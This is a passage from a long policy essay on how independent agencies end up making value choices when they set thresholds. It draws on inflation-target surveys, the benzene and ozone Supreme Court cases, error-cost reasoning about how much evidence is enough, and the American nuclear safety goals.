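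The economist Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed Americans in December 2023 and January 2024, after the inflation of 2021–23, for *Why Do We Dislike Inflation?* (2024). She gave 1,500 people structured questions and asked another 504 to answer in their own words. The main complaint was still that pay did not keep up with prices, and almost nobody could think of an advantage of inflation. She also repeated Shiller's question about whether people feel angry when they see higher prices in a store, and the answers were very close to those from the 1990s.

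The agreement also partly crossed party lines. About a third of Stantcheva's respondents ranked inflation first in a list of economic issues that included growth, unemployment and national defense, and Democrats and Republicans ranked the issues similarly. But Republicans were more likely to blame the government for inflation, while Democrats were more likely to blame businesses. When the list included social issues such as health care and abortion, 56 percent of Republicans and 32 percent of Democrats ranked inflation first.

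So the direction meets the tests of breadth and stability about as well as any political preference could. However, a question about inflation alone resembles asking the townspeople whether they want protection from floods. As the political scientist Kenneth Scheve notes of earlier surveys, most people will say that prices should be kept under control, even if they disagree strongly about how much this matters compared with other goals.

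### The price of low inflation

Scheve's *Public Inflation Aversion and the Political Economy of Macroeconomic Policymaking* (2004) used a survey question that made people choose whether the government should give greater priority to curbing inflation or to reducing unemployment. It combined 44 national surveys from 20 rich democracies between 1976 and 1997, with a total of 55,194 respondents. Only about 39 percent chose curbing inflation.

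Some of the variation came from economic conditions. People worried more about inflation when it was high and more about unemployment when that was high, as one would expect if their underlying preferences had not changed. But large differences between countries remained after Scheve adjusted for these conditions. He estimated that, with average inflation and unemployment, the chance of a typical citizen putting inflation first was 23 percent in Sweden, 40 percent in Britain and 48 percent in Australia. Within countries, people with higher incomes and people on the political right were more likely to choose inflation, while women and the unemployed were less likely.

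The standard economic model that Scheve uses shows why these differences matter even where everyone agrees on the inflation target. Suppose the target is zero, people trust the central bank to keep to it on average, and a shock such as a financial crisis would raise unemployment by ε percentage points if the bank did nothing. The bank can offset part of the rise by letting inflation go above zero for a while. Its best policy is to allow inflation of

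π = ε / (1 + θ)

where π is inflation and θ is the weight that society places on inflation relative to unemployment. In this simple model, each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point.

If a shock of 3 points hits a society where θ is 1, the bank should accept 1.5 percent inflation, and unemployment rises by 1.5 points. In a society where θ is 2, the bank should accept only 1 percent inflation, and unemployment rises by 2 points. Shocks go in both directions, so inflation averages zero in both societies. Their citizens could therefore agree entirely on the inflation target and still want different policies in every recession.

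Real central banks face this choice too. As Tucker described on Macro Musings, when inflation misses the target, the bank has to say how quickly it will bring inflation back. A quicker return usually means more job losses. A 2 percent target settles where inflation should end up, but officials choose how quickly to get it there.

Survey answers about this choice vary a great deal with the question. Shiller asked Americans to choose between ten years with 2 percent inflation and 9 percent unemployment, and ten years with much higher inflation and 3 percent unemployment. According to Marginal Revolution's *How the Public Views the Inflation-Unemployment Tradeoff* (2010), 75 percent of 113 respondents chose low inflation, even though they were told it meant 12 million unemployed instead of 4 million. (The blog gives the higher inflation rate as 10 percent a month, probably a slip for 10 percent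 a year.) This result and Scheve's 39 percent could both be right, since the countries, dates and questions all differed. But it would be rash to infer from either one a fixed rate at which people would trade jobs for lower inflation.

When Stantcheva asked people whether they generally prioritized low inflation or low unemployment, 41 percent gave the two equal weight, and a quarter put inflation first while remaining "mindful of unemployment". Republicans leaned more toward low inflation, and Democrats were more evenly divided. Many of these people probably did not feel they were giving anything up. Nearly all of them thought inflation and unemployment were related, but only about a quarter believed that one tends to fall when the other rises. Most associated high inflation with a bad economy overall.

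That belief is more reasonable than it may sound, because higher inflation brought no lasting gain in jobs in Kydland and Prescott's example either. The trade-off in such models is temporary, and it matters most when a central bank is trying to bring inflation down. People who have not noticed the trade-off may firmly oppose inflation and still object when the bank raises interest rates.

British opinion in 2026 fits this description. In a Bank of England (2026) survey, people put current inflation at 5 percent, well above the target, and 78 percent said faster price rises would weaken the economy. Only 12 percent thought higher interest rates, the Bank's usual response to high inflation, would be best for the economy, while 38 percent wanted lower rates. Some of them may doubt that higher rates reduce inflation, and others may think the harm from higher rates outweighs the benefit.

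### Whether the public agrees on 2 percent

The same British survey has asked for years about the target itself, which the government sets at 2 percent. The Bank of England's 2018 survey took place before the surge in prices, and its interviewers spoke to 2,134 people in their homes. The 2021 survey came early in the surge, and the 2024 and 2025 surveys came after it. The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose each answer.

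| Survey | Faster price rises would weaken the economy | Faster price rises would strengthen it | Target "about right" | Target too high | Target too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | 51 | 7 | 49 | 20 | 13 |
| August 2021 | 46 | 13 | 42 | 29 | 12 |
| May 2024 | 65 | 6 | 40 | 34 | 10 |
| May 2025 | 67 | 5 | 41 | 33 | 10 |
| May 2026 | 78 | 4 | 39 | 32 | 12 |

The Bank moved the survey online in 2020 and warns against close comparisons with earlier results. Even so, the direction of public opinion stayed the same through the surge, and opposition to faster price rises is now much greater than it was in 2021. Meanwhile, people were losing confidence in the Bank. In 2018, satisfied respondents outnumbered dissatisfied ones by 28 percentage points, but by May 2026 the dissatisfied were ahead by 2. People evidently still supported the goal while becoming less satisfied with the institution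 responsible for it, which is what one would hope to see if the goal is settled.

The level has much less support. No survey in the table found a majority that called 2 percent "about right", and the people who disagree mostly want a lower number. Americans seem to lean the same way. Afrouzi, Dietrich and colleagues, in *Inflation preferences* (2024), found that US consumers would on average like inflation of 0.20 percent a year, far below the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target. They also ran a randomized trial in which short narratives based on economic models changed people's answers, so the preferences that changed were probably not firm to begin with.

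The public did not directly choose the 2 percent inflation target. In Britain, Parliament tells the government to set a target consistent with price stability, and Tucker thinks a minister who set it at 10 percent could be taken to court. The Federal Reserve chose its own target and announced it in a 2012 statement. Tucker approved of the statement but thought the Fed should have encouraged more public debate. Officials told him they had talked to Congress behind the scenes, but this did not satisfy him.

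The public therefore broadly agrees that inflation should not be high, but not on an exact target. Most of the disagreement is between 2 percent and some lower figure. The Bank's question doesn't distinguish people who would prefer 1 percent but accept 2 from people who find 2 percent intolerable. If most of those who call the target too high would accept it, 2 percent is settled in the same sense that the middle flood wall might be.

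### Whether agencies create the agreement

An agency could create public agreement, though the argument so far has assumed that the agreement comes first. A central bank that keeps inflation low for a generation, and repeatedly explains why this is good, might produce the consensus that its defenders then cite to justify its independence.

The economist Bernd Hayo proposed a version of this in 1998. He argued that some countries have an "inflation culture", in which dislike of inflation and an independent central bank reinforce each other over time. He measured this dislike by using European opinion surveys to estimate how much more people cared about low prices when inflation rose. The economist Eelke de Jong, who reviewed the results in *Why are price stability and statutory independence of central banks negatively correlated?* (2001), reports that countries where people reacted more strongly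 had significantly lower inflation. These countries also tended to have more independent central banks, but in most cases that relationship was not statistically significant.

Even a strong correlation of this kind would not show which came first. De Jong adds that Hayo had no explanation for why the feedback leads one country to stable prices and an independent bank, and another to high inflation and a dependent one. De Jong suspects a third factor. In his own study of 18 rich countries, places where people accept large inequalities of power tended to have less independent central banks and, less clearly, higher inflation. Other economists have pointed to the influence of banks and other lenders, which may dislike inflation and lobby for an independent central bank. Scheve found some sign that people are more averse to inflation in countries where finance employs more of the workforce. He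 treated central banks mainly as a result of public attitudes, but conceded that they might also shape those attitudes and that he lacked the data to test this.

Some historical evidence suggests that the preference can come first. Tucker recalled on Macro Musings that President Jimmy Carter and his advisers turned to Paul Volcker, who brought down American inflation as chairman of the Federal Reserve, after realizing that the public was fed up with rising prices. In Britain, governments tried several ways of controlling inflation before they made the Bank of England independent in 1997. For about five years before that, the Bank published its advice on interest rates while ministers still set them, so voters and politicians could judge the advice before they gave up control.

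The British surveys also suggest that an agency may be unable to create public agreement even about its main target. By 2026 the Bank of England had been independent for almost thirty years, but only 39 percent of the public thought its inflation target was about right.

Public support for a policy can grow for good reasons after an agency takes it over. People who live through stable prices and like the result have learned something that gives them good reason to keep the policy. Their support is more worrying if it exists only because the agency controls most of the information, or because insulating the policy from politics has removed the alternatives from public debate. Support is more convincing when it survives a serious failure by the agency and when critics get a hearing.

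A legislature can't justify creating an independent agency by predicting that the agency will bring about public agreement, because any proposal could be justified that way. Supporters of an independent environmental regulator, for example, could claim that the public will agree once it has seen the results. Legislators who believe this can test it with an executive agency, or with published advice as Britain did, and make the officials independent later if the public does agree.

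### How strict the standard can be

Tucker could not want a settled preference to require near-unanimous support for an exact number over several decades, because no policy would meet that standard. It would exclude even low inflation, the main example of a policy he thinks suitable for delegation, since most people in Britain do not call the inflation target about right.

A standard that asked only for agreement on direction would let in almost everything, and environmental policy would pass as easily as monetary policy.

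A more useful standard would accept public agreement on a range, provided that elected politicians choose the level within it and most people can live with the result. Low inflation probably meets this standard, more easily in Britain than in the United States, because in Britain a minister who answers to Parliament sets the inflation target. Officials still decide how many jobs to risk to bring inflation back to the target, and the public has no settled view on that. Anyone who accepts independent central banks therefore has to accept that officials will make some choices about values, and cannot fairly reject another agency merely because its officials would also make some.

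The flood town is different because the disagreement covers nearly everything the agency would decide. Its people agree that they want a wall, but an agency that picked the height would be deciding whether their chance of a flood over the next 50 years should be 40 percent or half a percent, and how much tax they should pay for the difference.

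## How a delegated threshold can decide a question of values

Officials who picked the height of the flood wall would know they were deciding how much danger the town should live with, but real agencies often make such choices without being openly asked to. When a mandate is vague, officials have to choose a level that the legislature didn't specify. The same thing can happen under a precise mandate, because officials and scientists must decide how much evidence is enough, and a sensible answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

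### Benzene and the meaning of "significant"

Benzene, a solvent and an ingredient of gasoline, can cause leukemia in people who inhale it at work. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. Congress had ordered OSHA to set the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible," that no worker suffers material harm to health, even after a career of exposure.

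Benzene causes cancer, and nobody had shown any level of exposure to be safe, so OSHA assumed that no safe level existed. It read the law as requiring, in that case, the lowest limit that industry could meet without ruin, which it judged to be 1 ppm. This reasoning did not depend on how many lives the new limit would save, which OSHA thought the evidence was too poor to estimate.

Industry would have to spend about $266 million on equipment, up to $205 million on running costs in the first year, and $34 million a year after that. An industry witness calculated that the old limit caused at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. If that was right, the recurring costs alone came to about $100 million for each death prevented. OSHA rejected the estimate as too low.

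The Supreme Court ruled against OSHA by five votes to four, but no opinion won a majority. Justice John Paul Stevens, in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), wrote that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without considering either unsafe. He concluded that OSHA could tighten the limit only if it first showed that workers more likely than not faced a "significant" risk at 10 ppm.

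Stevens gave two examples to show what he meant by a significant risk. If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk would clearly be too small to count. If regularly inhaling gasoline vapor carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well want to reduce it. He left the risks in between to OSHA and accepted in a footnote that its decision would rest "largely on policy considerations".

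The two examples are closer than they look, because one is the risk of a single drink and the other is the risk of a habit. Five drinks a day for 70 years is about 128,000 drinks, which at one in a billion each gives a lifetime risk of about 1 in 8,000. The industry witness's estimate works out to about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which falls between the two examples. So even if everyone had accepted the industry's figures, the Court's test would not have settled whether the risk was significant.

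OSHA reissued the 1 ppm limit in 1987, this time with an estimate that a working life at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers. It also came to use 1 in 1,000 as a guide to which risks are significant. Only three of the nine justices had joined the part of the opinion that contains this figure, and Stevens had offered it as an illustration. In *A Note on the Benzene Case*, written while he was a law professor, Antonin Scalia concluded that the divided decision settled no legal question broader than whether the original regulation was valid.

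### The choice Congress avoided

Justice William Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote against OSHA for a different reason. He thought the Constitution required Congress to decide for itself, rather than delegate, whether to disregard a statistical chance of future deaths because preventing them would cost too much. For a substance with no known safe level, he wrote, the statute gave no indication of where to draw the line between more safety and less.

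Rehnquist supported this by tracing how Congress wrote the sentence. An early draft required the standard that best ensured no worker would suffer any harm, with no exception for cost or practicality. Senator Jacob Javits worried that this would demand absolute safety, and a committee added the word "feasibly". Senator Peter Dominick still thought the bill aimed at a utopia free of hazards and tried to delete the sentence. He settled for a version that protected workers from "material" harm "to the extent feasible".

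In court, the government read those words as requiring as much safety as an industry could afford, while the companies read them as requiring costs to be in proportion to benefits. Rehnquist called the requirement "a legislative mirage, appearing to some Members but not to others".

Justice Thurgood Marshall, who dissented with three colleagues, thought Congress had in fact chosen to put workers' health first, unless doing so would wreck an industry. He accused Stevens of inventing the significant-risk test and said it would leave workers to bear the danger whenever the science was uncertain. Justice Lewis Powell voted with Stevens but would also have required a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits.

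Experienced judges drew very different rules from the same sentence, which is some evidence for Rehnquist's view. A year later, in a case about cotton dust, the Court held that "feasible" means capable of being done, so OSHA did not have to weigh costs against benefits. Judges thus settled a central part of the dispute more than a decade after Congress passed the law.

### Clean air without a safe level

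The EPA faced a similar problem in 1997, when it tightened the national standards for ozone and airborne particles. Its mandate, to set standards "requisite to protect the public health", is easy to apply to a pollutant that is harmless below some concentration. But the companies and states that challenged the new standards argued that ozone and particles are harmful at any concentration above zero. If so, any standard above zero allows some illness, and the EPA had to decide how much to allow.

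A federal appeals court ruled that the EPA had no intelligible principle for setting its standards, because it had not explained "how much is too much". The court sent the standards back so that the agency could interpret its powers more narrowly.

In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It first held that the EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets these standards. Congress knew clean air would be expensive and dealt with expense elsewhere in the law, for example by letting states consider costs when they choose which polluters must cut emissions.

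The Court then held that Congress had given the EPA enough guidance. It read "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor looser than necessary, and said that a statute need not contain a "determinate criterion" for how much harm is too much. It also rejected the lower court's remedy, reasoning that if Congress had given away too much power, the agency could not fix this by declining to use some of it, because choosing which part to use would itself exercise that power.

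Even under this reading of "requisite," if every reduction in ozone prevents some illness, officials who stop above zero must decide which illnesses to leave unprevented. Justice Stephen Breyer suggested that they could consider the public's ordinary tolerance of the particular risk. People call football equipment safe, for example, even though its risks would make drinking water unsafe. Breyer was in effect telling officials to look for a settled public preference. This is sensible advice where one exists, but officials can't use it to choose a level when the public is divided over what the level should be.

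Stevens agreed with the result but wanted the Court to admit that the EPA was exercising legislative power. He pointed out that if Congress had written the ozone limit itself, everyone would have called it legislation. An advocacy brief in the case, then called *Browner v. American Trucking Associations, Inc* (2000), went further, arguing that Congress had knowingly given the EPA no principle for pollutants without a safe level. The brief is only half right, because Congress made one hard choice when it excluded costs, but left the EPA to decide how much illness was acceptable.

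### The law after *Consumers' Research*

The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes for giving away legislative power, both in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), challengers asked it to strike down a third. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress set no rate and told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect a "sufficient" amount. For the first quarter of 2022, the charge was 25.2 percent of the companies' relevant revenue.

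Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six justices, upheld the law. A statute has to make clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the limits of its authority, with more guidance when the agency's decisions affect the whole economy. She thought "sufficient" set both a minimum and a maximum, as long as Congress also answered the question "Sufficient for what?" Congress had done so by directing the FCC toward services that are affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already in use by a substantial majority of residential customers. The last criterion ties the agency's goal to something most of the public has already shown it wants.

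The challengers argued that Congress had to set a numerical limit. Kagan replied that a law allowing the FCC to raise up to $5 trillion would contain a number and still leave the agency free to do almost as it liked. Likewise, if a legislature capped a safety risk far above any level an agency would allow, officials would still make the real decision.

Justice Neil Gorsuch and two colleagues dissented because they considered the payments a tax, for which Congress must set a rate or a cap, and thought the statute's criteria too vague to substitute for either. But Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the three main opinions all stress proportionality, the idea that a larger power calls for tighter limits on discretion. Future courts could use this principle to require more precision in a statute that let an agency halt work on a major technology.

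Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but wrote separately about independent agencies. He objected that their leaders wield great power without answering to anyone elected, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, also titled *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). He proposed either letting the president dismiss them or applying a stricter test to the statutes that empower them. That test might include sending proposed rules to Congress for approval. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court has since let the president dismiss the leaders of most commissions, so the stricter test would now matter mainly for the Federal Reserve.

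Elected politicians can direct OSHA and the EPA, but the same vague words would be more troubling in the mandate of an agency they could not direct. Yet the constitutional test requires only that Congress give guidance, so a legislature can satisfy the Court and still fail Tucker's test because the public does not agree with the goal.

### Why legislators pass on disputed choices

The simplest explanation is that legislators want to avoid blame. Suppose Congress had voted on the benzene limit itself. A senator who voted for 1 ppm would have angered the companies that had to pay for it, and one who voted for 10 ppm might have been blamed for leukemia deaths. A senator who voted for safety "to the extent feasible" could claim credit with both sides and later complain to OSHA on behalf of whichever side lost. The political scientist Morris Fiorina formalized this argument in 1982. It implies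 that a deeply divided legislature has the most to gain from vague language, because a precise text would lose votes.

Another political scientist, Terry Moe, described a different motive in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989). The groups that win a fight over legislation know that their opponents may win the next election and take over the new agency. They therefore try to shield the agency from future politicians, even if this makes it work less well. Their opponents bargain for features that will weaken it. OSHA was one of Moe's cases. Congress gave appeals against OSHA's citations to a separate, independent board, which Stevens took as a sign that legislators feared giving the Secretary of Labor too much power.

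Tucker would insulate an agency only when its goal is secure, but if Moe is right, legislators have the strongest reason to do so when they expect the goal to be challenged.

Studies of delegation give these theories mixed support. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, in *Delegating Powers* (1999), examined more than 250 important American laws passed after the Second World War and found that Congress gave the executive less discretion when the other party held the presidency. John Huber and Charles Shipan, in *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), found that American state legislatures tended to write more detailed health care laws when they were in conflict with the governor and had the resources to do so. These results count against any general claim that disagreement produces vague laws.

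But both studies mainly measured conflict between the legislature and the executive, while the blame-avoidance theory is largely about conflict among legislators, which is harder to measure, partly because a vague law can hide it. Moe's theory has more direct support. David Lewis found in *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003) that Congress was more likely to insulate new agencies from the president when different parties controlled the two branches.

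Clean air law shows that legislators sometimes make hard technical choices themselves. In 1970 Congress ordered a 90 percent cut in certain pollutants from cars, despite a warning that this could force the automobile industry out of existence. In 1990 it wrote deadlines for meeting the ozone standard into law, from three years for slightly polluted areas to 20 years for the worst. So the technical nature of a subject does not by itself explain why a legislature leaves someone else to set the threshold.

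### How much evidence is enough

If Congress had defined a significant risk as a 1-in-1,000 chance of death over a working life, OSHA would still have had to decide, on poor evidence, whether the risk from benzene at 10 ppm exceeded that threshold.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that accepting a scientific hypothesis always involves a value judgment. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist must judge whether it is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

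A short calculation makes the connection exact. Let *p* be the probability that a harm is real. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, meaning what society loses by acting when there is no harm. Let *M* be the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse off society is if it fails to act when the harm is real. An agency that acts has an expected loss from error of (1 − *p*)*F*, and one that does nothing has an expected loss of *pM*. Acting is therefore better when

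*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*

which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the agency should act once the harm is more likely than not. If a miss is 19 times as bad, it should act once the probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + 19), or 5 percent. Conversely, anyone who knows the probability at which an agency acts can work out how it must be weighing the two mistakes.

| The agency acts when the probability of harm exceeds | One miss is as bad as this many false alarms |
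|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 |
| 20 percent | 4 |
| 5 percent | 19 |
| 1 percent | 99 |
| 0.1 percent | 999 |

The officials may have picked 5 percent without thinking about these ratios, because it is a common convention in statistics or because it sounded cautious. But if they apply it consistently, they are treating one miss as equal to 19 false alarms. They are also overruling people who would put the ratio at 2 or at 500, possibly without any debate.

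The benzene dispute over the burden of proof was partly a dispute about how to weigh workers' lives against costs to industry. Stevens required OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, which is roughly the 50 percent rule and treats needless regulation and a missed hazard as equally bad. OSHA presumed that every carcinogen was dangerous until someone proved otherwise, which amounts to acting at a very low probability and treating a missed hazard as far worse. The comparison is approximate, because Stevens also let OSHA make cautious assumptions when it interpreted the data.

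The same thing could happen with a capability threshold for AI. Suppose testers estimate a 10 percent chance that a new model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A regulator that blocks releases at 5 percent would block the model, while one that blocks them only above 50 percent would allow it, even if both accepted the testers' estimate.

### Whether ends and means can be separated

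The formula seems to separate the experts' job of estimating the probability from the elected politicians' job of deciding how bad each mistake would be. In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended the experts' part, arguing that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave it to others to act on it. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 percent has accepted another hypothesis, that 5 percent is the right figure.

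Heather Douglas raised a more practical difficulty in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She discussed experiments in which researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic industrial byproduct, and examined their livers for tumors. Some samples were borderline, and groups of pathologists who looked at the same slides counted different numbers of cancers. A pathologist who is unsure could reasonably lean toward calling a sample cancerous if missing a carcinogen seems worse than restricting a harmless chemical. A probability calculated from these counts may already depend on many such judgments.

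In its work on benzene, OSHA noted that exposures of 25 to 40 ppm could cause blood disorders other than leukemia. It described the usual practice as dividing the lowest level known to do harm by a safety factor of between 10 and 100. Starting from 25 ppm, a factor of 10 gives a limit of 2.5 ppm and a factor of 100 gives 0.25 ppm, so a limit of 1 ppm is too strict under the first factor and too lax under the second.

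OSHA also had to interpret a Dow Chemical Company study of 594 workers exposed to low levels of benzene. Three had died of leukemia, when the normal rate would have produced 0.2 deaths. Chance alone would produce three or more deaths in only about one such group in 900. But the workers had probably handled other dangerous chemicals, and the researchers found no leukemia deaths among people with much higher exposures. The researchers concluded that their study did not prove a link. OSHA agreed but counted the study as consistent with other evidence of danger. OSHA's policy was to hold studies that found no danger to higher standards of method.

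All of this is defensible if missing a carcinogen is the worse mistake. But the effects of these small choices multiply. An analyst who makes three cautious assumptions, each of which doubles the estimated risk, will get an estimate eight times as high as that of a colleague who makes none of them.

Nobody can separate ends from means completely, but a legislature can separate them further than the benzene law did. Experts can publish their results under each reasonable set of assumptions, so that politicians see how much depends on the choice of assumptions. Legislators can also settle much of the question of which mistake is worse, without setting a number, by deciding in advance who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. American pesticide law requires manufacturers to show that their products are safe, whereas Stevens read the workplace law as leaving the burden on the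 agency.

### Policy presented as science

Agencies often have reasons to hide the value choices in a threshold. In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued that agencies exaggerate the role of science in their limits on toxic substances, and so avoid answering for the policy choices behind them.

Wagner built on an idea from the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who wrote in 1972 about questions that sound scientific but that science cannot answer in practice. Weinberg calculated that testing directly whether a small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent would take about 8 billion mice. A regulator who needs an answer has to extrapolate from higher doses. Science can narrow the choice of extrapolation method, but the remaining choice, about which way to err, is one of policy.

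Agencies have reasons not to admit that a threshold depends on a value judgment. Judges usually defer to an agency's scientific expertise but may look harder at an openly political choice. Companies and campaigners can attack a value judgment more easily than a technical finding, and politicians would often rather tell voters that the science left them no alternative. Wagner recognized that some officials disguise their value choices on purpose and that others do not notice they have made any.

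Marshall had predicted something like this in 1980. He warned that if OSHA had to find a risk "significant" without data to support the finding, it would have to wait for deaths or deceive the public with a figure that meant little. Stevens replied that OSHA had not seriously tried to estimate the risk.

The Clean Air Act gives the EPA a similar incentive. The agency cannot set its ozone standard at zero without extreme consequences, but it may not cite cost as its reason for choosing a higher number. It therefore has to defend that number on health grounds, even if the health evidence alone does not favor it over a slightly lower one. The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Gary Marchant argued in *Shifting Sands* (2004) that the EPA had relied on science to justify its ozone and particle standards without stating any consistent principle for how much risk to accept.

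It is hard to tell how common the charade is, because outsiders can rarely know an agency's real reasons. Wagner supported her argument with examples and an analysis of incentives, and did not count cases. But even an occasional charade does particular harm to the argument for delegation, because legislators can correct a value choice only if they know that someone has made one.

### Filling a gap and settling a dispute

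Defenders of delegation can reply that this is ordinary government, since no law can foresee every case. In Whitman, the Supreme Court repeated an earlier observation that most executive and judicial action involves a degree of lawmaking. Defenders can also point out that the legislature can change the law if it dislikes the result.

Legislatures do sometimes use this power. In 1981 Congress allowed steelmakers up to three more years to meet air quality standards. In 2001 it repealed an OSHA rule on repetitive-strain injuries months after the agency issued it. But the repeal came just after a change of president, which probably mattered because a president can veto any attempt to overturn an agency's decision.

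Elected officials are least able to correct an agency when they disagree most. Suppose the House of Representatives wants a benzene limit of 5 ppm, while the Senate and the president want 1 ppm. If the agency chooses 3, the House will block anything stricter, and the Senate and the president will block anything looser. The same is true of any number between 1 and 5, so the agency can choose whichever it likes. If all three wanted a limit between 2 and 2.5, they would soon overrule an agency that chose 3. Congress may therefore leave a limit alone only because its members could not agree on another one.

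The reply is still right that legislators should not have to decide everything. When the EPA had to define "country elevators", a kind of grain store that Congress had exempted from certain pollution rules, it was filling a gap. Companies that disliked the definition could argue against it by appealing to what Congress was trying to do. The benzene limit was different, because people who agreed on the facts could still disagree about how much to spend to prevent a death, and both sides could find support in the statute. Rehnquist drew this distinction when he wrote that elected representatives must make "the hard choices, and not the filling in of the blanks".

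Most real cases fall somewhere between these two, and the error-cost formula gives a rough way to place them. Suppose nearly all legislators think a miss is between 10 and 30 times as bad as a false alarm. They would then want the agency to act once the probability of harm reached a threshold somewhere between about 3 and 9 percent. An official who chooses 5 percent is settling a detail they left open, and few people would have much reason to complain. Now suppose some legislators think the two mistakes are equally bad and others think a miss is 999 times worse. The first group would wait until the harm was more likely than not, and the second would act at one chance in a thousand. Any threshold the official picks would decide a dispute about values against at least one of these groups.

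## How acceptable risk was set in nuclear power, banking and medicine

Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and health officials have spent decades setting acceptable levels of risk, a decision that divided legislators tend to avoid. *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), written for the Federal Railroad Administration by Brian Ehrhart and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, notes that a mathematical model can estimate a risk but cannot determine whether it is acceptable. Regulators have developed a few standard ways of making that judgment.

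### Three ways to choose a number

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) identifies three main methods of setting acceptable risk in industries from aviation to shipping. Regulators infer what people will tolerate from the risks people already take, copy the limits of other industries, or weigh costs against benefits.

The engineer Chauncey Starr set out the classic version of the first method in a 1969 article in *Science*. He assumed that society had found, by trial and error, a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies. If so, one could use accident statistics to infer what risks people accept. For activities such as driving, flying and hunting, Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure with the estimated benefit in dollars. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary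 ones, and that the acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested Starr's assumption by asking 76 people in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, X-rays and nuclear power. The participants thought the current risk was too high for most of the items. The sample was small and came largely from one civic group, so the exact ratings may not hold for other people. But whatever the exact ratings, accident statistics show the risks people put up with, which may be greater than the risks they would agree to. Someone who drives to work on a dangerous road may have no other way to get there, and may never have learned how dangerous it is.

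The most common way to set a limit is to copy an existing one, according to Koessler and colleagues. For example, to recommend limits for trains carrying natural gas, the Federal Railroad Administration's review surveyed limits around the world and adapted those of a fire-safety standard for gas plants, partly because they fell in the middle of the range. Copying is a reasonable way to avoid an eccentric answer, but if every regulator copies the others, a number can spread across the world after only one of them has argued for it.

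Few regulators have set a risk limit by systematically weighing costs and benefits. Shipping regulators came close, but they borrowed their standard from aviation, which had good statistics and an excellent safety record. Using company revenue as the measure of benefit, they calculated aviation's ratio of benefit to deaths and applied it to ships.

### The American nuclear safety goals

In 1954 Congress required that civilian reactors provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety, and left regulators to work out what that meant. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how they did so. For two decades they required cautious engineering without saying how much risk remained. They had no method for estimating that risk until 1975, when a government study calculated the likelihood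 and consequences of reactor accidents.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania made the omission harder to defend, and a presidential commission told the NRC to explain its safety objectives. The NRC's expert advisory committee proposed trial numbers the next year, using coal as the main comparison. Pollution from a coal plant that generated 10 billion kilowatt-hours would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people, so the committee suggested that a nuclear plant producing the same electricity should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths, and preferably fewer than two. It also suggested that operators spend up to $1 million to prevent a delayed cancer death and $5 million to prevent an early death.

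Other proposals showed how much freedom these methods left. Two engineers at General Atomic, a reactor company, offered a choice between allowing 100 later cancer deaths and allowing 0.1 from an accident with a 1-in-10,000 chance per reactor each year. Starr, by then at an electricity research institute, proposed an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 per person per year, which he equated with the risks of routine living.

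The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, public interest groups and universities. It published a draft for comment in 1982, began a two-year trial of a revised version in 1983, and adopted the final policy in 1986. The policy has two goals in words. Nuclear plants should bring individuals "no significant additional risk to life and health", and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. The NRC then gave two numerical objectives:

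- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes.

Americans then had about a 1-in-2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first objective, 0.1 percent of that risk, was 1 in 2 million. The NRC thought this was low enough that people living near a plant would have no special concern. But it added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant, in effect conceding that the limit could have been set elsewhere.

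The public had not agreed beforehand on an acceptable level of risk and was still arguing about whether to build reactors. In 1976 voters in seven states, including Oregon, rejected measures to restrict nuclear plants. In 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident, Oregon voters approved one. The workshops and comment period let more people take part, but they couldn't show that the public had come to agree on 0.1 percent.

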